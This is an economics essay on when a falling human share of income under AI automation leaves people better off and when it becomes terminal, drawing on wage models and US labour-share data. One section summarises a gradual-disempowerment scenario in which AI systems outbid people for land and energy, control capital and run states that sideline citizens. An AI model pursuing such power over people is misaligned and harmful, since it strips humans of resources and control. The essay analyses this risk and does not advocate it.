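# When losing market share to more efficient AI systems is benign and when it is terminal

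## Share, level and survival: the basic arithmetic

As artificial intelligence (AI) systems become cheaper and more capable, they take over work from people, and more of the economy's income goes to whoever owns the machines. If this continues, human workers will hold a smaller share of the economy, and so may human owners and many of the activities that people value. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much that matters. A small share of an enormous economy could leave people richer than they are now, or it could shrink until they cannot pay for food. Because the share falls in both cases, a falling share is not enough to predict which will happen.

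Small shares are common and often harmless. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives the example of Italy, which earns far less in total than the rest of the world. Italians still earn higher wages than they would if they were the only people on Earth, because they can trade with everyone else. According to the essay, something similar will probably happen once machines can do everything people can, but human wages could also fall to zero.

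### From shares to levels

A *share* is the fraction of a total that a group or activity holds. The total may be income, wealth, sales or a physical resource. The *level* is the absolute amount held. By definition,

level = share × total

If a group receives 60% of a total income of 100, its income is 60. If the total then grows to 300 and the group's share halves to 30%, its income rises by half, to 90. A group's income equals its share times the total by definition, so predicting it requires a theory of what changes the share and the total. The two are rarely independent, since the technology that cuts a group's share often also makes the total grow.

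For changes over time the useful version is in growth rates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so for small changes

growth of the level ≈ growth of the total − rate at which the share falls

The rate of loss here is a percentage of the share itself. A share that falls from 60% to 56% has lost four percentage points, or about 6.7% of its starting value. The approximation is slightly less accurate when the yearly changes are large. The exact form is 1 + growth of the level = (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*), where *g* is the total's yearly growth and *d* is the fraction of its share that the group loses each year.

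Suppose a share halves every ten years. Each year it shrinks to about 0.933 of its previous size, a fall of about 6.7%. To hold the level constant, the total must grow by 1/0.933 − 1, or about 7.2% a year. If the total grows by only 3% a year, the level changes by a factor of 1.03 × 0.933 = 0.961, so it falls about 3.9% a year and halves in a little over 17 years. As a rule of thumb, the level holds up as long as the total doubles at least as fast as the share halves.

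The world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year. The International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% in 2026 after 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). India, the fastest-growing major economy, is near the break-even rate at 7%. Forecasts that allow for much better AI are still below that rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists and other experts, the median economist expects the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in 2050, and by 3.5% in a "rapid" scenario where AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. AI experts in the same survey expect 5.3% in the rapid scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. An economy doubles in about twenty years at 3.5% and in thirteen or fourteen at 5.3%, so a share that halves every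 decade shrinks faster than the economy grows in either case.

That assumption is severe, though. The *labour share*, the part of national income paid to workers in wages and benefits, has fallen far more slowly. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) puts the US share at 67.8% in 1987 and 58.4% in 2019, a relative decline of just under half a per cent a year. Growth in national income of half a per cent a year was enough to offset that decline.

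Very fast growth also makes it harder for workers' total pay to fall. A drop in the labour share that would ruin workers at 3% growth would leave them much richer at 25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, raises the possibility of wages below subsistence in an economy that grows by 25% a year or more. At 25% growth, total pay falls only if the labour share shrinks by more than a fifth every year, which means halving about every three years. This could happen if machines able to do nearly all work arrived within a few years.

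### What the money has to buy

Income matters for survival because of what it buys. The *real level* is the level divided by the price of what the holder needs, which for a household means mostly food, housing and energy. If the price of these necessities rises 2% a year relative to other goods, the break-even growth rate in the example rises from 7.2% to about 9.3% (1.02/0.933 = 1.093), because the total has to make up for the price rise as well. At 3% growth, the real level falls by about 5.8% a year instead of 3.9%. Over thirty years, a 2% annual rise makes necessities 81% more expensive relative to other goods.

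The table shows the example over thirty years. In every row, the share falls to an eighth of its starting size, and the total, the level and the real level start at 100.

| Yearly growth of the total | Total after 30 years | Level | Real level, if necessities become 2% a year dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 243 | 30 | 17 |
| 7.2% | 800 | 100 | 55 |
| 9.3% | 1,450 | 181 | 100 |
| 25% | 80,800 | 10,100 | 5,570 |

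These figures are for a whole group, whose total can move differently from the average for its members. If the number of members grows by 1% a year, the break-even rate for each member is about one percentage point higher. The total can also fall when the average does not. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model an economy close to full automation and find that total labour income can shrink while average income in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises, because fewer jobs still need a person. Data on the pay of people in work would not show this loss.

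### The floor, and the way back

The *survival floor* is the real income below which a person, group or activity cannot continue. For a person, it is roughly the cost of staying alive. An orchestra must sell enough tickets to pay all its players, because it cannot perform a symphony with half of them. Anything with a large minimum size reaches its floor early as its income falls, perhaps while that income still looks respectable.

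How long a household can withstand a decline in income depends on how far it starts above the minimum it needs to survive. A household with four times that minimum, losing 5.8% of its real income a year, reaches the minimum in about 23 years. At the same rate of loss, a household that starts with twice the minimum reaches it in half the time. The same fall in the labour share can therefore be an inconvenience in a rich country and an emergency in a poor one.

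Falling below the floor need not be final. A worker who loses a job may earn nothing for a year and recover, if there are savings to spend or a government that pays unemployment benefit. Without savings or benefit, the same year without wages could be fatal. So the definitions of the two kinds of decline need a condition about reversal:

- *Benign decline* is a fall in share during which the real level stays above the floor and does not shrink towards it.
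- *Terminal decline* is a fall in share that takes the real level below the floor, with no means left to reverse it.

Many real cases will meet neither definition. A household whose income falls every year but still covers the rent is in neither benign nor terminal decline, because the outcome depends on whether the fall stops in time. The means of reversing a decline can also disappear before anyone needs them. Savings run down, skills go out of date, and a group that could once have voted itself a pension may no longer have the votes. Someone well above the floor can lose all of these without feeling poorer at the time.

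### Whose share, and of what

The phrase "humanity's share" lumps together several things that can move in opposite directions. The four most important are human labour, human-owned capital, the activities people value, and political influence. A few terms from economics help distinguish them.

A *wage* is what an employer pays for a given amount of work. *Capital* means things made by people or machines and used to produce other things, such as factories, robots and computer chips. Its owners earn a return on it. The *marginal product* of a worker or a machine is the extra output from adding one more while everything else stays the same. In the standard theory of competitive markets, each earns about that much. In economic models, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do all economically valuable work.

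*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a study of work and growth after AGI, makes that last definition precise. In its model, some finite amount of computing power can replicate what a person does in any kind of work. That amount may be very large, so an economy with AGI can still leave some jobs to people because the computers have better uses. The stock of computing power grows without limit, while a person's wage can never exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Wages stay positive and on average end up higher than before AGI, but the labour share goes to zero because total wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing. Whether wages would hold up this well is in dispute, but the case shows that a share can vanish without any fall in the level.

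Less drastic automation pulls wages in two directions. It moves tasks from workers to machines, which lowers demand for labour, but it also cuts costs and expands output, which raises demand for labour. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models AI as a separate kind of capital that takes over some tasks but on balance makes workers more productive. In the model's main case, the gain from higher output is larger and the real wage rises, but if AI can replace workers easily enough, the loss of tasks outweighs that gain and the wage falls. Wabenga Yango places that threshold well above the usual estimates of how easily machines replace workers, though those estimates can only be based on machines that firms have already used.

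Wages can fall sharply while owners' income grows. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners, all of them human. Income later rises to 400, but workers receive only 5% of it. Their pay has fallen from 60 to 20, while owners' income has risen from 40 to 380. Total human income has quadrupled, yet anyone who lived on wages alone has lost two thirds of their income. Someone with a modest pension fund may be better off than before. If AI systems came to control some of the capital for themselves, total human income would be lower, even though the labour share would be the same.

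An activity can decline while the people who used to do it prosper. A country's violinists could become rich and its orchestras still close, because audiences prefer something else or because nobody needs the salary any more. An activity can also survive as a hobby long after people have stopped earning a living from it.

Economic growth does not make up for a lost share of political influence, because the total amount of influence does not grow. A group with a tenth of the votes still has only a tenth when the country gets richer. Something similar holds for what Forethought calls contest goods, such as legal services, marketing and weapons, where much of the value comes from having more than the other side. Doubling both sides' legal budgets in a lawsuit, for example, does not improve both sides' chances of winning. People who count on growth to protect their standard of living may therefore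 be unable to defend it in court or at the ballot box.

Old elites are a rough historical example of how a group can lose one of these holdings and keep another. In an interview published by Robert Wilbin, a guest points to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. As far as the guest understood, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. English kings lost nearly all their power but kept their position. A single number called "share" can't describe what happened to either group, though the guest was speaking from memory and gave no figures.

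### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction. It examines a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in each, without any sudden takeover. It counts people as disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

In the economy, *relative disempowerment* means that people keep significant wealth and purchasing power but gradually lose relative economic influence. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but people still benefit from growth because they own capital or the government redistributes income. Their prosperity may hide this loss of influence. *Absolute disempowerment* means that people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and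 raw materials, which would raise the price of necessities even as output grew. Or firms might stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, once human customers accounted for too little of the market.

Kulveit and colleagues also apply the terms relative and absolute disempowerment to culture and to states. Their example of relative disempowerment in culture is Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and exchange between tribes are in some ways livelier than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. Similarly, a state run largely by AI might provide safer streets and better services while its citizens lost influence over it. Under absolute disempowerment, the state treats its citizens as threats or inconveniences. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one domain to speed up losses in the others, until the loss of influence becomes effectively irreversible.

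Relative and absolute disempowerment overlap with benign and terminal decline but do not match them. Relative disempowerment can count as benign because it can leave the real level unchanged, yet Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential. That judgement depends on whether a smaller share is bad in itself. Their absolute disempowerment also covers people who have enough to eat. In one version, markets become too fast and complex for anyone to take part in, and people live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and sheltered by systems they neither understand nor influence. These people are above the survival floor, possibly far above it, but they have no way to respond if the food stops coming, so someone or something else determines how long they stay there.

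## Wages when machines can do all the work

Several economists have modelled an economy in which machines can do every job. In most of these models, labour's share of income goes to zero, but wages may level off, collapse or rise forever, depending on a few easily overlooked assumptions.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are *gross complements* if a growing supply of one lowers its own share of income, and *gross substitutes* if it raises that share. Lorries and drivers are complements. If the number of lorries doubles but the number of drivers doesn't, lorries stand idle and drivers can ask for more money. A self-driving lorry is a substitute for a driver.

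Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, separate the possibilities with a production function on two levels. On the upper level, physical capital *K* (buildings, machinery, chips and robots) combines with cognitive work *S* to make output *Y*:

Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ)

On the lower level, human work *H* and AI combine to make the cognitive work:

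S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. The exponents θ and ω determine how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when the exponent is negative, substitutes when it is between zero and one, and perfect substitutes when it is exactly one, so that a fixed amount of AI always replaces one unit of human work. AI changes ω but not θ, which Growiec and colleagues take to be negative because a robot and its instructions are useless without each other.

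People's share of the pay for cognitive work is β(H/S)^ω. The table shows this share as AI grows, with β = 0.5 and the amount of human work fixed. It also shows the pay for one unit of human work, measured in units of cognitive work and starting at 1.

| AI per unit of human work | Complements (ω = −1) | Substitutes (ω = 0.5) | Perfect substitutes (ω = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | share 50%, pay 1 | share 50%, pay 1 | share 50%, pay 1 |
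| 100 | share 99%, pay 3.9 | share 9%, pay 5.5 | share 1%, pay 1 |
| 10,000 | share 99.99%, pay 4.0 | share 1%, pay 50.5 | share 0.01%, pay 1 |

Workers are paid far more in the middle column, where they receive less than 1% of the total, than in the left column, where they receive almost all of it. In the left column, people complement the machines and limit the total, so workers get less than they would from a tiny share of the much larger total in the middle column. Pay here is measured in cognitive work, though, which becomes cheap if chips, robots and factories don't multiply along with it. If it becomes nearly worthless, a worker who earns fifty times as much of it gains little.

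Growiec and colleagues work out how income is divided in the long run if AI keeps growing faster than human work. As long as AI is only a tool, its share of income falls towards zero, and workers and the owners of physical capital divide the income between them. The same eventually happens if AI takes over most essential tasks but some still need a person. Workers move there, their work becomes the scarce part of production, and a growing share of spending goes to those tasks. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, the usual explanation of why haircuts get more expensive while televisions get cheaper. AI's share may rise for a long time before it falls.

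If AI can do every essential task, labour's share of income goes to zero. The share going to AI software eventually does too, since software can run on as much hardware as there is. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of hardware and other physical capital. So in the long run labour's share depends on whether any essential task still needs people, however few such tasks there are.

### Restrepo's model

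What a worker earns once no such task is left is the subject of Restrepo's model. Any type of work in it can use people, computing power ("compute") or both:

work done = human labour + compute / α

Here α is the compute that it takes to replicate one unit of human labour, a finite amount that differs between types of work.

Restrepo then divides work by its importance for growth. *Bottleneck* work must keep expanding if the economy is to grow without limit, because otherwise its price would explode. Restrepo's examples include growing food, producing energy, science, logistics and national defence. *Supplementary* work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming ever more valuable. Arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and academic economics may be supplementary.

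Machines end up doing all bottleneck work. Suppose only people ran the electricity grid. Compute would expand the rest of the economy until the grid limited further growth, and the value of running the grid would rise until it was worth using compute to do it. People may still work on the grid alongside the machines, but their labor would no longer limit what the economy can produce.

From then on, a worker is worth the compute that they save. Restrepo measures this in *compute-equivalent units*, the compute needed to replicate the most computationally demanding work a person can do. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

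output = A × (compute + compute-equivalent of all workers)

where A is the output from one more unit of compute. Supplementary work adds a further term with an upper limit. Before AGI, people and computers might multiply each other's contributions, so that without people there would be no output at all. Afterwards the contributions simply add up. It follows that

wage = A × the worker's compute-equivalent

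labour share = compute-equivalent of all workers / (compute + compute-equivalent of all workers)

People who do supplementary work that firms have not automated earn less than the wage formula gives. If they earned more, firms would find it worthwhile to automate their work.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At 10^17 each, eight billion people perform 8 × 10^26. The world's computers currently perform about 10^21, so by the share formula labour would receive more than 99.999% of income. This does not describe today's economy, because the formula applies only after machines have entered all bottleneck work. Labour's share falls to half when computers reach 8 × 10^26 operations a second. At 10^54, which Restrepo gives as a possible long-run total, it is less than one part in 10^27.

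The wage formula does not include total compute. Once machines do most of the work, each doubling of compute roughly doubles output and halves labour's share, so the two effects cancel. The fall could be gradual. By Restrepo's figures, world computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace going from 10^21 to 8 × 10^26 would take a little over fifty years.

Wages do better if AI also does science. In one version of Restrepo's model, compute improves technology as well as producing goods. Restrepo does not draw this conclusion, but the equation for output implies that wages then keep rising. If compute grows at a rate *g*, wages grow at *g*/β and output at *g* + *g*/β, where β (unrelated to the weight above) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With compute growing by 20% a year and β = 4, wages would grow by 5% a year and output by 25%, so labour's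 share would still go to zero.

### Better off than when?

Restrepo uses a thought experiment to argue that total wages end up higher after AGI than before it, or at least no lower. Suppose a representative 1% of workers move to a zone without AGI and produce things the old way. If production has constant returns to scale, so that twice the inputs give twice the output, they produce 1% of what the whole workforce produced before AGI. The outside economy loses their marginal product, which under competition equals their wages. Competitive markets already allocate work so that no such move can raise total output. The movers therefore cannot produce more in the zone than they earned outside it, so total wages cannot be lower than before AGI.

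This argument works only if the zone needs nothing except people. If it also needs land or energy, it has to compete for them with the AGI economy, and the argument fails. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that the total income from labour, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, and that people own those inputs just as they own their labour. However, people who own no land or other scarce inputs could still be worse off if their wages fell.

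More importantly, the proposition's baseline is an economy with no computing power at all. It rules out only wages below those of a world without computers, which may be well below today's. Restrepo's online appendix shows how wages can fall during the transition. Total wages equal output minus the income from compute. Adding compute without changing the algorithms never lowers total wages, but a new algorithm can, because it may raise the income from compute by more than it raises output. The proposition also concerns workers as a group. If firms automate each task as soon as an algorithm for it exists, automating the last task that needed a skill always cuts the pay of the people who have that skill.

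Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), economists at MIT and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, respond to Restrepo in *Discussion*. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson which found that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving their marginal product if the shareholders of AGI firms gained overwhelming political power.

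The objection to constant returns seems less worrying for workers. Restrepo's model applies this assumption to what people want to buy as well as to how firms produce it, but as people get richer, they shift their spending towards things like health care, education and entertainment. If they prefer human nurses and teachers, the model's wage forecast could be too pessimistic.

### A threshold where wages collapse

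Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how badly the final stage of automation can go. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by the compute a machine needs for each. Automation starts with the tasks that need the least compute and moves up. A unit of capital and a unit of labour are equally productive in tasks that machines can do, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so producing more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

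As automation advances, the available capital has to cover more tasks, while workers crowd into fewer. Labour stops being scarce when

fraction of tasks machines can do = K / (K + L)

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. With equal amounts of the two, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks, and with ten times as much capital as labour, at 91%. Past the threshold there are more workers than the remaining human tasks can use. The surplus workers do the same tasks as machines, and everyone's wage drops to what a unit of capital earns.

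In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are strong complements, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Once machines can do about 83%, wages start to fall, eventually by some 85%. By the model's formulas, output grows by more than a quarter during this fall, which is far too little to offset the drop in labour's share from 78% to 9%.

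After the collapse, the wage in this example is exactly what it would be with no automation, so Restrepo's result only just holds here. Workers are no worse off than in a world without machines, but they earn 85% less than at the peak. Much of the difference between the two papers' forecasts, one apparently optimistic and the other pessimistic, comes from the year each uses for comparison.

The example holds capital fixed. In reality, automation raises the return on capital, so people invest more, and the larger capital stock moves the threshold up. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. They first suppose that tasks can be unlimitedly complex, so some always need people. They also suppose that the fraction needing people shrinks by a constant percentage each year. With the values they use in their simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in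 the long run, and their formulas give the following results.

| Yearly fall in the fraction of tasks that need people | Long-run wage growth per year | Labour's long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | 0% |
| 15% | 6% | 0% |
| more than 18% | 0%, after a collapse | 0% |

In this example, faster automation helps workers up to a rate of 9% a year and hurts them beyond it. In the 15% row, wages grow forever while labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. (The March 2024 version of the paper gives labour's share here as tending to one. That must be an error, since wages growing at 6% in an economy growing at 18% become a negligible part of it.) The percentages are only illustrations, and 18% growth is far outside experience.

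If there is a limit to how complex human tasks are, machines eventually reach it and the wage falls to the return on capital, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after twenty years and after five. In the five-year case, wages collapse after about three years. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

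Several things could soften or worsen these results. Wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs, such as priest or judge, for people even though machines could do them. Automating research raises the returns to both labour and capital. Slowing automation down can bring workers large gains, but the economy loses a growing fraction of its output. With a fixed supply of land or minerals, the results are worse, and wages eventually fall to the return on capital even if some tasks always need people.

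### Is there a ceiling on what a person can earn?

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, has a more hopeful result. Labour's share goes to zero in this model too, even without new technology. A person can own any number of machines but has only one body to work with, so as people save, capital grows relative to labour, machines get cheaper relative to wages, and firms automate. This requires what Ray and Mookherjee call self-replication, meaning that robots and machines can produce more robots at a finite cost with no human help. In their worked example, if a robot does half of a person's work or less, automation never starts and labour keeps 50% of income. If robots do more than that and the economy keeps growing, labour's share goes to zero.

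Wages can still grow without bound. Ray and Mookherjee consider an occupation that robots have almost entirely taken over and compare one more person there with one more robot. If the person is worth ten robots in some occupations, a thousand in others, and so on with no upper limit, every wage grows forever, but if there is a limit, every wage is limited too. The result also depends on retraining not becoming ever more expensive, and on people continuing to buy some of everything in roughly stable proportions as they get richer.

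Restrepo's compute-equivalents are an upper limit of this kind, and so is the most complex human task in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. Much of the disagreement about long-run wages is therefore about whether replacing a person can take an unlimited amount of machinery. The amount is probably limited where customers care only about the result. Korinek and Suh point out that the brain's computing capacity is finite, and a job that a finite brain can do seems unlikely to need infinite compute. If the amount is limited, wages can keep growing only if technology makes each unit of compute more productive, as in Restrepo's version with science.

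The exception would be work that people value because a person does it. Restrepo doubts that the "human touch" puts any job beyond the reach of machines, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless team of superhuman ones. Thompson and colleagues respond with the example of sport, where human struggle is much of what spectators pay for. Sport alone could not sustain wages across the world. But if people kept spending a steady share of their growing incomes on things that only humans could provide, that work would be a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, and pay for it would rise with the economy.

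### Gains from trade and a living wage

According to a popular argument, people will always have well-paid work because of *comparative advantage*. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. Superhuman AI would likewise have more valuable uses for its time than some of the work people can do. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this idea, in which people are like ants that still have something to offer.

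The standard objection is that horses had a comparative advantage too. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, replies that engines were perhaps a hundred times better than horses at everything, which made them close to perfect substitutes, while AI's lead over people will vary from task to task. An AI might be worth a thousand software engineers but only two economists. Even workers with and without a college degree are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution just under 2 (the middle column of the first table uses exactly 2). Tabarrok adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, and that they will own the AI and spend some of the proceeds on things other people make.

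Uneven ability helps workers less than Tabarrok suggests. In Restrepo's model, the compute needed to replace a person also varies between tasks, yet wages still stop growing unless technology improves. When one trading partner is vastly larger than the other, it produces some of nearly everything and its costs set the prices, whereas in textbook examples each side usually specialises. Uneven ability determines which job a person should take and how much it pays, but it doesn't make that pay grow with the economy.

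Tabarrok's own figures show how low the pay could go. If an AI that can do the work of two economists rents for $100 an hour, a human economist can earn up to $50 an hour. If firms build more chips until the rent is $1, the limit falls to 50 cents. The economist has the same comparative advantage as before, because using the AI for an hour's worth of economics would still mean giving up 500 hours' worth of programming.

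This is close to the reply of Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI. Tabarrok reports that Barnett agrees AGI won't make human labour worthless but thinks it may make it worth less than the cost of staying alive. Barnett models AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so billions of AI workers amount to a huge increase in the labour supply. Wages fall until the stock of capital grows to match, which may take a long time, and they may never fully recover if the best sites for factories are already in use. Korinek and Suh's model supports this reply, because everyone in it has a job on both sides of the threshold and the wage still falls by 85%.

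Tabarrok accepts that employment guarantees no particular wage. His case for good wages rests on technology and investment, which raised pay in the past even as the human workforce multiplied. Barnett also allows that faster innovation could more than make up for competition from machines. Tabarrok worries most about fairly expensive robots with roughly human intelligence, which would replace many workers without adding much to technology or income. That stage could well be temporary, but even ten years would be a long time for workers whose wages no longer cover their rent.

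None of these models includes the price of food or shelter, so they don't show whether the wages they predict are enough to live on. In Restrepo's formula, that depends on whether the compute a person saves is worth more than the person's living costs. According to Tabarrok, horses could pull as much as ever, but engines had made food and transport so cheap that a horse's work no longer covered the cost of its upkeep.

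## What the labour-share figures show

No economy has yet automated all its work, so nobody can test these models directly. But economists have decades of data on a slower fall in the labour share, and the US records are among the longest and most detailed.

The standard US series starts in 1947 and comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government agency for data on jobs and pay. Workers' share was 66.2% in the last quarter of 1960 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000. In the second quarter of 2026 the share fell to 52.8%, the lowest in the series, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Most of the fall has happened in this century. The share lost less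 than 0.1% of its value a year between 1960 and 2000, and about 0.7% a year after that. (The figure for 2000 comes from an older edition of the data, so these rates are approximate.)

All these figures are for the nonfarm business sector, which produces about 76% of US gross domestic product (GDP). The sector excludes farms, government, non-profit organisations and households, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Pay includes wages, benefits and employers' contributions to benefit plans. Popular Information calls the labour share a share of GDP, a common mistake.

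A second measure divides the pay of all employees, including those in government, by gross domestic income, the total income earned from production. In the first quarter of 2026, wages were 42.0% of that total and benefits were 9.0%, according to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind*. By the third quarter, their combined share had fallen to 49.6%, and 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The 50% line has no economic significance, and this measure does not count any of the income of the self-employed as pay.

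Small movements in either series mean little, because the agencies revise their estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the share for the last quarter of 2025 at 53.8%, then a record low. Sethi, in *Productivity*, gives a later estimate of 54.4%. The record of 52.8% may not hold either. September's data imply that the share fell by about 3.4% over the year to the second quarter, but in November the Bureau put that fall at 1.8%. The share kept falling in the third quarter, when the index in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), which sets 2017 to 100, went from 94.4 to 93.7. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% that quarter while labour costs per unit of output fell by 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

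### Did pay fall too?

Hourly pay equals output per hour times labour's share of that output. Output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since 1947. At that rate, an hour of work produced about 3.9 times as much in mid-2026 as at the end of 1960. Labour's share fell by a fifth, so hourly pay rose to about 3.1 times its 1960 level, measured in the things businesses sell. Consumer prices rose faster than the prices of business output, so the amount an hour's pay could buy only roughly doubled.

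Pay also rose after 2000, when labour's share fell fastest. If productivity had grown by only 1.5% a year throughout, as it did in the weak period from 2007 to 2019, hourly pay would still have risen by about 22%, again adjusted for the prices of what businesses sell. The bureau's September indexes allow a direct comparison for the years since 2017.

| Nonfarm business, 2017 to second quarter of 2026 | Change |
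|---|---|
| Output | +27% |
| Labour share | −7% |
| Hourly pay at consumer prices | +9% |
| Hours worked | +6% |
| Total pay at consumer prices | +16% |

For the average worker, the decline in labour's share was benign until recently. In the first half of 2026, however, real hourly pay fell by 1.2%, probably mainly because of inflation. Over the year to the second quarter, labour costs per unit of output rose by 1.4%, while the price of that output rose by 5.0%. If prices had risen by 2% and pay had been the same, labour's share would have fallen by about 0.6% instead of 3.4%. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that oil prices drove the inflation, so the fall in labour's share over this period is weak evidence about the effect of machines.

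An average can also hide losses. It counts a chief executive's bonus as labour income, so it can rise while most people's pay stands still. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Real Wage Trends, 1979 to 2019* (2020), the real hourly wage rose over those forty years by about 41% for a worker at the 90th percentile, about 9% for the median worker and about 7% for one near the bottom. Women's real wages rose at all three levels, but median and low-paid men earned less in 2019 than their counterparts did in 1979. These figures leave out benefits, which grew faster than wages.

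Machines probably caused some of these absolute losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, compare groups of workers by how much routine work they did in industries that automated quickly. They estimate that automation cut the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8% between 1980 and 2016. These men's decline was neither benign nor terminal, because their real wages fell towards the floor for decades without reaching it, while the country's average pay rose.

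### Problems of measurement

Some of the decline may come from how statisticians divide self-employment income between labour and capital. A self-employed plumber's income, for example, pays for both work and tools. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour for their work as employees in their sector, and counts the rest of their income as capital income. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) estimate that this procedure accounts for about a third of the decline in the headline measure up to that time.

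Depreciation, the loss of value as equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, is part of gross output but is nobody's income. Suppose a firm produces 100, pays its workers 53 and needs 15 to replace worn-out equipment. Labour gets 53% of gross output but 62% of the 85 left after depreciation. Computers and software lose value faster than buildings, so as firms buy more of them, labour's share of gross output can fall even if its share of the remainder is steady. The bureau's series measures the gross share, so it could fall for this reason as firms buy AI chips, which become obsolete quickly.

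Accounting rules for software and research have a similar effect. Statisticians used to treat this spending as a running cost but now count it as investment, which adds to measured output and to capital's income. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, find that this change accounts for the whole long-run decline in the US labour share. The decline is still real, since firms do spend more on software, but its measured size depends heavily on the assumption that all the income from software belongs to its owners and none to the people who wrote it.

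Official pay figures capture only part of the value of the shares and options that firms give their staff, which makes the decline in labour's share look larger than it was. Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan (2023) find in *Human Capitalists* that including this pay removes much of the decline since the 1980s. Nearly all of this additional pay goes to highly skilled workers, so including it barely changes the figures for other workers.

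Housing explains less of the fall in labour's share than some commentators suggest. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, from ITIF, a think tank that promotes technology, points out that wages and salaries rose by 68% between early 2015 and early 2026, while rental income, including the rent homeowners notionally pay themselves, rose by 92%. It attributes the difference to a shortage of new houses. This is a fair criticism of the measure based on gross domestic income, but the bureau's series leaves out owner-occupied housing and has still fallen to a record low.

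### Rival causes

A Reuters report in GDN Online lists the usual explanations for the fall in labour's share of income: weaker unions, manufacturing moving to cheaper countries, automation and, potentially, AI. Economists would add cheaper equipment and the market power of large firms.

Elsby and colleagues find that labour's share fell most in the industries most exposed to imports. They estimate that this exposure could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points that the payroll share lost over about 25 years. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) look at many countries and attribute about half of the decline to cheaper equipment, especially computers, which led firms to use more capital and less labour. Unlike the trade explanation, theirs also covers countries that gained factories from trade.

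*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues, 2020) finds that the typical firm's labour share hardly changed, but sales moved to very large, profitable firms that spend little of their revenue on pay. These firms might be more efficient than their rivals or might face too little competition. *The Rise of Market Power* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) supports the second explanation. It estimates that the average US firm's markup over the cost of making one more unit rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in recent years. Economists who count more of a firm's overheads as costs find a much smaller rise.

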